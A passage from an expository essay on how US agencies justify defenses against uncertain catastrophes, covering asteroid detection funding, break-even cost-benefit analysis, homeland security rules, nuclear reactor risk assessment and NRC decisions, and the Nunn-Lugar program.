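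The main remedy is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that grew out of a 2016 proposal. Infrared helps because dark asteroids reflect little sunlight but still give off heat. NASA gave the project less than it requested for 2021, and in 2023 the project received $90 million against NASA's projected need of $174.2 million. The shortfalls delayed the work and raised its cost. The estimated cost rose from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and the launch slipped from 2026 to no later than June 2028. For comparison, the most expensive system in the 2003 study had a price of $416.8 million in 2003 dollars.

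The NASA Office of Inspector General blamed this on tight budgets and a culture that favors exploration. None of it happened because anyone was waiting for better evidence. Planetary defense competes for money with missions such as Mars rovers, and scientists have tended to value it less because its purpose is practical. As of May 2025, NASA's planetary defense office had one full-time civil servant. In a 2023 survey, however, six in ten Americans said that monitoring dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA.

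In the spring of 2025, NEO Surveyor was being assembled and tested on schedule, but it had no spare money left to cover unexpected problems. As of October 2026, its launch deadline is 20 months away. After launch, the telescope should need 10 to 12 years to finish the catalog, so NASA can expect to meet the 2020 target around 2040.

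## How do regulators weigh disasters of unknown probability?

Regulators trying to prevent a terrorist attack or a banking collapse can't work out the odds the way NASA's astronomers could for asteroid strikes, because the odds depend on what people choose to do. American agencies still have to argue that rules to prevent these disasters are worth their cost, but they can do so without a trial and sometimes without estimating how likely the disaster is.

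### What an agency has to show

Most federal rules fall under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. The order requires an agency to use the best information it can reasonably obtain, and to adopt a rule only after a "reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs. If the rule would affect the economy by $100 million a year or more, the agency must also give a full cost-benefit analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the branch of the Office of Management and Budget that reviews rules before agencies issue them.

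"Justify" is weaker than "outweigh", the word in President Reagan's earlier order. A reader of *U.S. Regulatory Updates to Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected in the comments that benefits could now justify costs without exceeding them. The author replied that agencies rarely adopt rules whose monetized costs exceed their benefits, because a strong analysis helps a rule pass OIRA review and survive court challenges.

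In 2014 the Department of Transportation required backup cameras in new cars, although the benefits it could put a dollar value on were less than the cost. Sunstein (2024), a legal scholar who ran OIRA under President Obama, writes that this valuation left out benefits such as sparing parents the lifelong anguish of killing their own children while reversing. He adds that financial regulators constantly face this problem, since nobody can say with much confidence how much reducing the risk of another financial meltdown is worth.

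OMB's instructions for regulatory analyses are in Circular A-4, first issued in 2003. For rules with effects above $1 billion a year, OMB wants a formal analysis of the uncertainties that assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. Agencies can use expert judgment to fill gaps in the data. They can also consider postponing a rule until they know more, provided they count the cost of the delay.

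Under the 2003 version of OMB's Circular A-4, reproduced in Yale Journal on Regulation's *Redline of 2023 OMB Draft Circular A-4*, analysts should use professional judgment to decide which unquantified benefits matter, and should consider a "threshold" (break-even) analysis. In "unusual cases" where they can't produce any numbers, they should discuss the issues and evidence in words. OMB also warned that people may overestimate the probability of an incident they can picture vividly.

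So American regulators must give a reasoned estimate or a reasoned explanation of why there isn't one. This standard requires much less evidence than a trial would provide, and it leaves a lot to the agency's discretion. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls disasters whose probability nobody can quantify a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis, and it describes OMB's 2003 guidance on them as vague.

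### The 2023 revision and its repeal

The Biden administration's OMB rewrote the Circular in November 2023, and the new version dealt with catastrophes more directly. If a rule might prevent one, OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) allowed the agency to count the long-run effects on future generations as well as the immediate harm. OMB also acknowledged that a benefit may be impossible to quantify because the relevant experiment is infeasible or unethical. In that case, it advised agencies to describe the data or analysis that would supply the number, even if nobody could yet carry it out. It is reasonable to ask the same of anyone seeking money without outcome evidence, since writing the description takes little effort.

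The revision lowered the default discount rate to 2%, from the 3% and 7% that agencies had used since 2003. At 2%, avoiding $1 million of harm 50 years from now counts as about $372,000 today, far more than at either older rate.

OMB's April 2023 draft also recommended break-even analysis when an agency can estimate the damage from a catastrophe but not how much a rule would change its probability. *U.S. Regulatory Updates to Benefit-Cost Analysis* welcomed this because officials would probably find probability estimates for man-made catastrophes too speculative.

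Agencies had to use the new Circular for proposed rules from March 2024 and for most final rules from January 1, 2025, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). The Trump administration rescinded it that month and restored the 2003 version, according to Cordes (2026), one of the draft's peer reviewers. President Trump's order also required agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, but it exempted homeland security rules.

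Executive Order 12866 itself is still in force. Biden had raised its threshold for the largest rules to $200 million a year, but OIRA's July list, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), uses $100 million again. An agency that wants to regulate against a catastrophe in 2026 can therefore still use break-even analysis, but without the explicit language about future generations.

### Break-even analysis

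Suppose a security rule costs $C$ a year, one attack would cause damage $L$, and the yearly chance of an attack without the rule is $p$. If the rule removes a share $r$ of that chance, its expected benefit is $rpL$ a year. The benefit equals the cost when

$$p=\frac{C}{rL}$$

A rule that costs $300 million a year and halves the chance of a $30 billion attack breaks even if the annual chance of an attack without the rule is $300 million divided by $15 billion, or 2%. The rule therefore pays for itself if attacks would otherwise happen more than once every 50 years on average.

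Officials can now argue about whether attacks are more or less frequent than that, which is easier than agreeing on an exact probability. But the answer of 2% depends on the assumption that the rule halves the risk, and an agency often knows as little about $r$ as about $p$. Only their product matters, and it has to be at least $C/L$, which is 1% here:

| Share of attacks the rule prevents | Yearly chance needed to break even | Average gap between attacks |
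|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100 years |
| 50% | 2% | 50 years |
| 10% | 10% | 10 years |
| 2% | 50% | 2 years |

An agency that reports only one row of such a table can make nearly any rule look reasonable. It helps to test the rule's components. For example, if the rule requires scanners, testers can try to smuggle dummy bombs past them and count how many get through.

OMB treats break-even analysis as an aid to judgment and doesn't tell agencies to adopt every rule that seems likely to clear the threshold. Sunstein has argued for relying on it much more heavily. Relying on it works well when there is some outside evidence about the disaster's probability $p$, such as a record of past attacks or a range that most experts accept. Without such evidence, the agency can calculate how likely the disaster must be to justify the rule, but doesn't know whether it is that likely.

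### Identity cards and body scanners

When OMB (2003) published the original Circular in a report on federal regulation, it also answered public comments on how to analyze homeland security measures. Many rules from the new Department of Homeland Security had the same problem. It was fairly easy to estimate the damage from another attack like the one on September 11, 2001, but not the chance of one.

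One example is REAL ID, a set of federal standards for the driver's licenses that people show to board a plane or enter a federal building. In its 2007 proposal, the Department of Homeland Security put the cost at about $23 billion over ten years. It calculated that the standards would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of an attack by 3.6 percentage points, assuming an attack would cause about $64 billion of immediate damage. Including longer-run losses raised the total damage to about $375 billion and lowered the required reduction to 0.6 points. The department did not estimate how many attacks the licenses would prevent.

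These thresholds are reductions in risk, so the risk without REAL ID has to be higher. There was some reason to think better licenses would help, since the 9/11 Commission found that all but one of the 19 hijackers had obtained American identification documents, some by fraud. But a careful attacker could still use a passport or a genuine license. If the new licenses stopped one attack in ten, the chance of an attack without them would have to be 36% a year on the lower damage figure, or 6% on the higher one.

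The long delay in enforcing the law allows a rough check. The department issued its final rule in January 2008, but airports did not begin enforcing it until May 2025, and there was no attack on the scale of 2001 in those 17 years. At 36% a year, the chance of such a quiet period would have been about 1 in 2,000. At 6% it would have been about 35%. The lower damage figure therefore can't justify the proposal unless the licenses are much more effective than one in ten, while the higher one still might. (States were already issuing some of the new licenses during the delay. The final rule was also less than half as expensive as the proposal, which lowers all the thresholds.)

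The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have been the most persistent critics of homeland security spending on these grounds. In 2011 they examined the full-body scanners that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was installing at airports, which would soon cost $1.2 billion a year. They assumed that a successful bombing would cause $2 billion to $50 billion of damage, and that the scanners would reduce the risk by only 5 to 10% because passengers already passed through other security. On average, the scanners would break even only if terrorists tried to bring down more than one plane from an American airport every two years. The two best-known bombers of that period, who hid explosives in a shoe and in underwear, had boarded in Paris and Amsterdam, where the TSA's scanners would not have screened them.

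TSA nevertheless relied on its own break-even analysis when it issued a formal rule on the scanners in 2016. The machines had already been in airports for years when a court ordered the agency to go through the usual public comment process.

Mueller and Stewart applied the same reasoning to all the extra homeland security spending since 2001, about $75 billion a year. They calculated that to justify the spending, the measures would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year like the attempted car bombing in Times Square in 2010, or more than four a day.

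Security surely deters some attacks that nobody hears about, so the small number of attacks understates the danger without it. But the number of deterred attacks would have to be enormous to justify the spending, and the police and the FBI were uncovering only a few serious plots a year. The comparison with small attacks is also a little unfair, because much of the spending is meant to prevent very large ones. At $64 billion of damage per attack, and with Mueller and Stewart's implied assumption that the extra spending removes 45% of the risk, the budget would break even at about 2.6 attacks a year, which is still far above any plausible rate.

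### Precautionary principles

Some people would rather not make regulation depend on estimates like these at all. They appeal to a precautionary principle, which has many versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that if there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few people dispute this version, and it is compatible with Executive Order 12866. Stricter versions would block an activity until its supporters prove it safe.

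Sunstein objects that the demanding versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, including the precautions. A government that bans nuclear power because of the risk of an accident may burn more coal, which kills people through air pollution and warms the climate. A rule against any policy that might cause serious harm would therefore forbid both allowing nuclear power and banning it. In his view, people think the principle gives them guidance only because they overlook one of the risks.

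Cass Sunstein accepts precautions against very large disasters. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), he argues that people sometimes ignore the expected value of a huge but unlikely loss, and that politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come later. He therefore argues that regulators should weigh such losses at their expected value at least, and might pay somewhat more than that to prevent them, as people do when they buy insurance.

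Standard economics explains this extra payment. A household with $100,000 and a 1% chance of losing $80,000 has an expected loss of $800. But if a dollar matters more to the household when it has less money, it should be willing to pay more than that to remove the risk. Under the simplest assumption, that a dollar matters twice as much when the household has half the money, it should be willing to pay about $1,600. Including this effect in a break-even analysis roughly halves how probable such a loss must be for preventing it to be worth the cost.

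OMB's 2023 revision told agencies to account for risk aversion in this way. According to OMB's published reply to comments (OMB 2023), a group of business organizations called the presumption arbitrary and cited an earlier article by Sunstein against the precautionary principle. OMB answered that risk aversion is an ordinary feature of rational preferences, whereas the precautionary principle usually means more caution than is best for people's welfare. This distinction is sound because a regulator can be risk-averse and still reject a rule that costs too much.

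When nobody can assign probabilities, Sunstein thinks regulators may sometimes use *maximin*, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied without limits, maximin would stop anyone from crossing a street, so he restricts it to cases where the precaution neither costs too much nor risks a comparable disaster. This is reasonable, but regulators still have to decide how much is too much. A regulator who would spend $300 million a year on an unknown risk but not $300 billion must have some idea of how large the risk might be, so maximin doesn't really avoid the break-even calculation.

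### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that cost-benefit analysis can fail completely when a catastrophe is uncertain enough. He used climate change as his example, and economists call his result the dismal theorem.

Let future consumption be $C=e^y$, where today's level is 1 and $y$ is the growth between now and then. In a standard model, the value of one extra dollar in the future is proportional to $C^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ measures how quickly money loses value as people get richer. With $\eta=2$, a dollar is worth four times as much to people with half the consumption. To decide how much to give up today for a guaranteed dollar in the future, an analyst averages this over all possible futures. If growth follows the familiar bell curve, with known mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average is finite:

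$$E[C^{-\eta}]=e^{-\eta\mu+\eta^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Nobody knows the true variance, so people have to estimate it from a limited record. This uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely than they are under the bell curve. The distribution has a *fat tail*, meaning that the probability of outcomes declines slowly as they get worse. The value of an extra dollar in those outcomes grows exponentially, faster than their probability declines, so its average value is infinite. In the model, society should give up nearly everything it has today for a tiny amount of insurance against the worst futures.

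Weitzman did not recommend this. He took it to mean that the results of a climate cost-benefit analysis depend mostly on the analyst's assumptions about extreme outcomes, for which there is almost no data.

William Nordhaus, who built one of the leading economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. It requires a fat tail, and it also requires the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. People don't behave as though they value money that way, since they accept small risks of death every day to save a little time or money. If they did value it that way, society would have to spend almost everything on any one of the many remote threats that might reduce consumption to zero. Nordhaus also pointed out that governments can learn over time and tighten their climate policy if warming turns out worse than expected.

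Nordhaus is right about the infinity, and a limit on the possible loss removes it, but the analyst then has to choose a probability. If the worst case is the death of everyone in the United States, about 340 million people, the loss at $10 million each is $3.4 quadrillion. Reducing its yearly chance by one in a million is worth $3.4 billion a year, while reducing it by one in a billion is worth $3.4 million. No evidence is good enough to tell those two reductions apart for a disaster that has never happened. Weitzman's broader point therefore still holds for the most extreme disasters. It is much less of a problem for the moderately likely ones on which Shulman and Thornley base their argument for more spending.

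### When worthwhile projects compete

Cost-benefit analysis usually evaluates one project at a time. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this can lead to bad decisions when a society faces several catastrophes at once. Even if preventing each one would be worth the cost on its own, preventing them all may be a mistake.

In an illustration based on their model, with $\eta=2$, a society faces five equal threats, each of which could permanently reduce its consumption. It would give up at most 20% of its consumption forever to remove any one threat while the other four remain. Removing one costs 15%, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

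Once the society has removed one threat, however, it can expect a richer future, and an extra dollar is worth less to a richer society. To remove a second threat, it would now give up only 16.7% of what it has left. The limits for the third, fourth and fifth are 14.3%, 12.5% and 11.1%. The second project is still worth its 15% cost, but the third is not. Removing all five threats would leave the society slightly worse off than removing none.

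This effect matters only for projects that take a noticeable share of everyone's income. A $300 million rule costs less than 0.002% of American consumer spending, so an agency can ignore the effect, as NASA could when it evaluated its telescopes. Rapidly giving up fossil fuels, or halting a major technology for a long time, might be large enough for the effect to matter. Advocates of several very expensive precautions can't justify adopting all of them just by showing that each one passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

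### Precaution and the Iraq war

Jessica Stern, who studies terrorism, and Jonathan Wiener, a law professor, noticed that the Bush administration had adopted something very like a precautionary principle for national security while resisting it in environmental policy. In its 2002 security strategy, the administration argued for acting against serious threats "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Cheney thought the government should respond to even a 1% chance that terrorists were getting help to build a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty.

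In the earlier example, halving a 1% yearly chance of a $30 billion attack is worth $150 million a year, half the rule's cost. If officials treat the attack as certain, the same rule appears to be worth $15 billion a year, or 50 times its cost, and almost any measure would pass such a test.

The administration invaded Iraq in 2003, largely because it believed that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and might give them to terrorists. Inspectors later found no stockpiles, so the evidence of the hazard was wrong. Stern and Wiener's main criticism, in *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006), is that a government that counts only the risk it is trying to prevent will overlook the risks its response creates. The risks of the war included civilian deaths, new recruits for terrorist groups, the theft of weapons in the chaos after the invasion, and less attention to other threats. This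 criticism would apply even if inspectors had found the weapons.

Many of these harms occurred. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and American intelligence agencies concluded in 2006 that it had become a "cause célèbre" for jihadists. Some of this was foreseeable. Before the invasion, Nordhaus had published estimates that the war could cost the United States from about $100 billion to nearly $2 trillion.

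Break-even analysis can include such side effects. If a measure has a yearly chance $q$ of causing a new harm $H$, the threshold becomes

$$p=\frac{C+qH}{rL}$$

If the security rule above had a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a $30 billion disaster, the baseline risk would have to be 3% a year, instead of 2%, for the rule to break even. The hard part is getting officials to estimate the probability $q$ and the harm $H$ of a disaster caused by a policy they already favor. OIRA can ask regulators about such side effects, but it does not review a decision to go to war, because that is not a regulation. Stern and Wiener wanted a similar review for major counterterrorism measures, with someone other than a measure's sponsors weighing its side effects in advance and checking the results afterwards.

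## How are defenses against reactor accidents justified?

Meltdowns are too rare for anyone to judge a safety measure by counting them. But people regularly test a reactor's parts, so engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from how often those parts fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, uses such estimates to decide which extra safety measures are worth requiring. By law, it can't consider cost when requiring the most basic measures.

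### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

*Probabilistic risk assessment* estimates the chance of a rare accident by combining the rates of the failures that lead to it. The analyst starts with an *initiating event* that disturbs the plant, such as a power cut, and then draws an *event tree*, a diagram of what happens if each safety system succeeds or fails.

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so pumps have to keep water flowing over it. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once every 25 years, or 0.04 times a year. Either of two diesel generators can run the pumps, and each fails 5% of the time. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can cool the fuel until the power returns, but it fails 10% of the time. (These numbers are made up.) The tree has four branches:

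| What happens after the power cut | Calculation | Times per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diesel works | 0.04 × 0.95 | 0.038 | Safe |
| First diesel fails, second works | 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.95 | 0.0019 | Safe |
| Both diesels fail, steam pump works | 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.9 | 0.00009 | Safe |
| Everything fails | 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.00001 | Core damage |

The plant should therefore suffer core damage from a power cut once every 100,000 years. In a real assessment, analysts repeat this calculation for broken pipes, fires, earthquakes and many other initiating events, and add up the results to get the *core damage frequency*. They can then estimate how often radioactive material would escape from the containment, the strong structure around the reactor, and how many people it would harm.

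There is good evidence for many of the individual inputs to reactor risk estimates. The United States has more than 90 reactors, so an event that occurs at each reactor once every 25 years on average happens almost four times a year nationally. Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Event Rates* (2023) compiles such rates from plant records. Operators also regularly start their diesel generators to check that they work. The estimates for human error and very large earthquakes rely much more on judgment.

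### When one cause disables everything

Multiplying the failure rates is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose that 10% of each diesel's failures come from something that stops both, such as contaminated fuel. The chance that both fail is then about 0.7%, not 0.25%, and core damage becomes 2.8 times as likely. A third diesel would make total failure 20 times less likely if the failures were independent, but only about 28% less likely with the shared cause.

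The risk is greater if the initiating event also disables the safety systems. A flood that cuts outside power and disables both diesels and the steam pump would cause core damage every time. If it happens once in 10,000 years, it is 400 times rarer than the ordinary power cut but contributes ten times as much risk. An analyst who leaves out the flood will greatly underestimate the risk, however good the data on diesels.

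In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled several of one reactor's safety systems at once, including its emergency cooling, and the operators had to improvise to keep the fuel covered with water.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full assessment of this kind was the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), which the NRC published later that year. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT analyzed two American reactors and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (years of operation by one reactor). The study's Executive Summary estimated that 100 reactors had about a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing 1,000 people, the same as meteorites.

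Critics attacked the study for its risk comparisons, missing data and faulty calculations, as the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts. The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the method but not of the precision Rasmussen's team had claimed. Lewis told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, in *Nuclear Reactors*, that his group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had "greatly understated the uncertainty".

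In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the Executive Summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the industry's defense of the study, written by the contractor Science Applications, argued that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12 but conceded that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

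Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misunderstood the problem and cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk. One accident couldn't show whether the team's estimate of 1 in 20,000 was right, but the team had been right about which failures deserved attention. The best argument for risk assessment is that it can show which weaknesses matter most even when its estimate of the total risk shouldn't be trusted.

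### Fukushima and the predicted rate

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, left only one of its diesel generators working, and led to three meltdowns. The physicist M. V. Ramana argued soon afterwards that severe accidents had been much more frequent than risk assessments predicted, and that these assessments dealt badly with single events that disable several safety systems.

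By then the world's power reactors had run for about 14,400 reactor-years, and five had suffered major core melting: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 2,900 reactor-years. At the *Reactor Safety Study*'s rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of core melts was 0.7, and the chance of five or more was about 1 in 1,100.

This calculation treats the Fukushima meltdowns as independent, when they all had the same cause. Counting accidents instead of reactors gives three, and the chance of three or more at the predicted rate is a little under 4%. The Chernobyl reactor was also a Soviet design very different from the two reactors Rasmussen's team studied. American reactors had one meltdown in about 3,600 reactor-years, which is compatible with any rate from roughly 1 in 650 to 1 in 140,000 per reactor-year.

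So the record is good evidence against applying the 1975 figure to every reactor, but weak evidence about any particular plant. Supporters of risk assessment can also fairly argue that the fault at Fukushima lay partly in what people chose to put into the assessment. In 2008, engineers at the plant's owner calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters, far above the height the plant was designed for, but the company did not act on the result in time.

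### Adequate protection and the backfit rule

The NRC has two routes for requiring a safety measure at an existing plant. The first comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. If the NRC decides that a measure is necessary for adequate protection, it must require the measure regardless of cost. A federal appeals court confirmed in 1987 that the NRC cannot consider cost when making that decision.

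Most other upgrades have to pass the *backfit rule*. The NRC must find that the change would bring a substantial increase in protection, and that this increase justifies the cost. (The rule also exempts changes that bring a plant into line with requirements it was already supposed to meet.)

Adequate protection has no numerical threshold, but the NRC adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes how they were derived. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbor's risk of accidental death. Americans had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so a plant should add at most 1 in 2 million to that annual risk. A similar goal covers cancer. The NRC then worked backwards from the harm a release would do to set benchmarks of 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and 1 in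 100,000 a year for a large early release of radioactive material.

If every American reactor only just met the first benchmark, the country would have about one core-damage accident a century. But the benchmarks are goals, and the commissioners can decide that a measure is necessary for adequate protection without calculating how much it lowers the risk. Their most important decision about evidence is therefore whether to justify a measure on those grounds.

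### Backup equipment and filtered vents

On March 12, 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered every American plant to prepare for a long loss of power and cooling. Plants had to keep portable pumps and generators in protected places and arrange for more to arrive from elsewhere. The NRC treated these measures as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs.

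Adding portable pumps without trial evidence was arguably reasonable, because the hazard had just occurred and plants could test the equipment by connecting it and turning it on. The pumps are also useful against many initiating events, including ones that analysts have missed.

The NRC was much less willing to require filters. Thirty-one American reactors had Mark I or Mark II containments, which are relatively small, so steam and hydrogen can quickly build up to a dangerous pressure. Operators can open a vent to relieve the pressure, but if the core has melted, this also releases radioactive material. A filter on the vent would trap much of that material.

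Another of the March 2012 orders had required reliable vents at these plants, but only for conditions less severe than a melted core (NRC, 2012). That November the staff gave the commissioners four options: leave the order as it was, require vents that would work in a severe accident, require filtered vents, or set a performance standard and let plant operators decide how to meet it. The staff recommended requiring filtered vents.

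According to Power Magazine, the NRC estimated that a filtered vent could cost up to $15 million, while others put the equipment alone at $30 million or more. The NRC's staff admitted that the benefits it could quantify would not by themselves exceed the costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents* quotes the staff as saying that filters were justified once the commissioners considered qualitative factors, such as the importance of containment to "defense-in-depth", the principle of having several layers of protection in case one fails. On that basis, the staff's regulatory analysis concluded that filters passed the backfit rule.

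The case for a filter depended heavily on the accident rate, as a rough break-even calculation shows. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 a year, a reactor with 20 years left to run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, so without discounting, a $15 million filter must prevent $15 billion of harm per accident to pay for itself. At the worldwide rate of 1 in 2,900 a year, it needs to prevent only about $2.2 billion. At either rate, a filter would prevent only part of the damage, because it can't stop radioactive material that escapes by another path and doesn't reduce the damage to the reactor itself.

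The commissioners were wary of the qualitative argument, and the NRC asked its staff for earlier cases in which qualitative factors had justified a change that the numbers alone might not have. In March 2013 the commissioners voted 4 to 1 against ordering filters. *NRC commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*, from the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, reports that only the chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, supported an order, while three others preferred to consider filters through the slower process of writing a rule. The NRC did order stronger vents that would work after a core had melted. In 2015 it dropped the planned rule because further analysis had found that filters would reduce an already very low risk by too little to pass the NRC's test.

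The staff's argument had some merit, since an extra layer is most valuable when the risk assessment is wrong, and no one can reliably estimate how likely that is. But the same argument would support adding more layers after the filter without end. The commissioners were right to ask for a limit, though they could have found one by estimating how wrong the assessment would have to be for filters to be worth their cost.

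The decision also shows that governments do not fund every plausible defense against catastrophe. The NRC never asked for a trial of filtered vents, but it rejected them against its experts' recommendation, largely because the measurable benefits were too small.

### The 2025 executive order

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations. His order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), says the agency has tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" with too little regard for the cost. It calls for "data-backed thresholds" that focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks", and for strict limits on when the NRC can demand design changes during construction.

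The order set a November 2026 deadline for the final rules, but the NRC did not publish its main reactor proposal until July. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists February 26, 2027 as the expected date for the final version, so the order's central changes are not yet in force.

The NRC's proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would separate "design basis events", which a plant's main safety systems must be able to handle, from rarer events that get less demanding treatment. Draft guidance would sort events by how often the initiating event occurs and by some qualitative criteria. Applicants could disregard some events if they were not credible. The NRC expects the whole package to save itself and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting, not counting any change in accident risk.

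The frequency of the initiating event is a poor measure of danger on its own, though it makes sense to spend less effort on rare events that would do little harm. In the example above, the flood is 400 times rarer than the power cut but contributes ten times the risk. The NRC says it chose this approach partly because estimating the frequency of whole accident sequences would usually require a full risk assessment, which the older licensing rules don't demand. Existing requirements for a total loss of AC power, as happened at Fukushima, would stay in place.

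In March 2026, the NRC completed Part 53, a separate set of licensing rules that relies much more heavily on risk assessment. Developers can choose whether to use these rules. According to Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, those who do must make risk assessment central to classifying safety equipment and to planning for emergencies and security.

Since 2009, the NRC has required designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant. In April 2026, under a different executive order, it adopted a rule that will end this requirement. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Moves to Again Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026) reports the agency's view that the assessment is not needed for adequate protection and that its safety benefit doesn't justify the costs and design constraints. Opponents replied that the NRC had undervalued the benefit. Without a credible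 estimate of how often terrorists would attack a reactor this way, neither side can calculate whether the benefit justifies those costs and constraints.

The president's order directed the NRC to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer, and to consider fixed limits instead. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the agency kept the assumption because the scientific evidence does not currently support the idea that radiation is safe below some dose. The agency would still drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable".

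In E&E News's *Trump forces showdown over nuclear regulation*, Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, which favors more nuclear power, said the White House had not ordered the NRC to change its safety threshold. That is true of the order's text, but its effect will depend on which risks NRC staff judge credible. The agency has been losing the people best placed to make that judgment. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks" (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule*).

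## How was the Nunn-Lugar nuclear security program evaluated?

In 1991 Congress paid to secure and destroy Soviet weapons through a program officially named Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), which most people call Nunn-Lugar after its two Senate sponsors. Nobody knew how often a collapsing nuclear power loses control of a weapon, because none had collapsed before, whereas the NRC's engineers could look up how often a diesel generator fails to start. The Pentagon has run the program ever since, and for most of that time reported its progress mainly by counting destroyed weapons.

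### The 1991 emergency

Communist hard-liners attempted a coup in the Soviet Union in August 1991, and President Mikhail Gorbachev asked the United States for help in dismantling some of the country's nuclear weapons, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Improving Metrics for the Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2012). When the country broke up that December, it had about 30,000 nuclear weapons, including about 4,000 in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, new states with severe economic and political problems.

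Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat, had first backed a plan to spend $1 billion of the defense budget on aid to the Soviets, but it had too little support. In November he and Richard Lugar, a Republican, offered a narrower amendment. It let the Pentagon transfer up to $400 million from its existing accounts to help transport, store, guard and destroy Soviet weapons and stop them from spreading to other countries. The Senate passed it 86 to 8.

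The senators relied on expert judgment. Researchers at Harvard, with a foundation grant, had studied what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons if the country fell apart, and one of them, Ashton Carter, briefed senators shortly before the vote. Nunn said he knew of "no more urgent national security challenge". The case for the program included no estimate of how likely a theft or an unauthorized launch was, and Congress did not ask for a pilot project. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Carter set out the detailed plan, from tagging the weapons to cleaning up the sites, in January 1992, a month after the amendment funding the program became law.

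A rough break-even calculation suggests that this was enough to justify a first payment. If a stolen weapon killed 100,000 people in a city, the loss would be $1 trillion, valuing each life at $10 million. The $400 million would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one such explosion by 1 in 2,500. With thousands of weapons in four new countries, a reduction of that size was plausible. But the same calculation would justify almost any proposal related to nuclear weapons, so it is a better argument for starting the program than for continuing it without checking the results.

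Evidence of the hazard soon improved, as two cases showed that theft was more than a hypothetical danger. In 1992 an engineer at a Russian plant in Podolsk stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time, and in 1994 police in Prague seized another 2.7 kilograms. Neither quantity was enough for a typical bomb.

### The scorecard

The Pentagon tracked its progress with a one-page scorecard. The last edition, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), covers work up to May 31, 2013. These are some of its figures:

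| Item | Held around 1994 | Done by May 2013 | Target for 2018 | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 | 82% |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 | 72% |
| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 936 | 695 | 748 | 93% |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 | 83% |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 | 100% |
| Trainloads of warheads moved | n/a | 616 | 829 | 74% |
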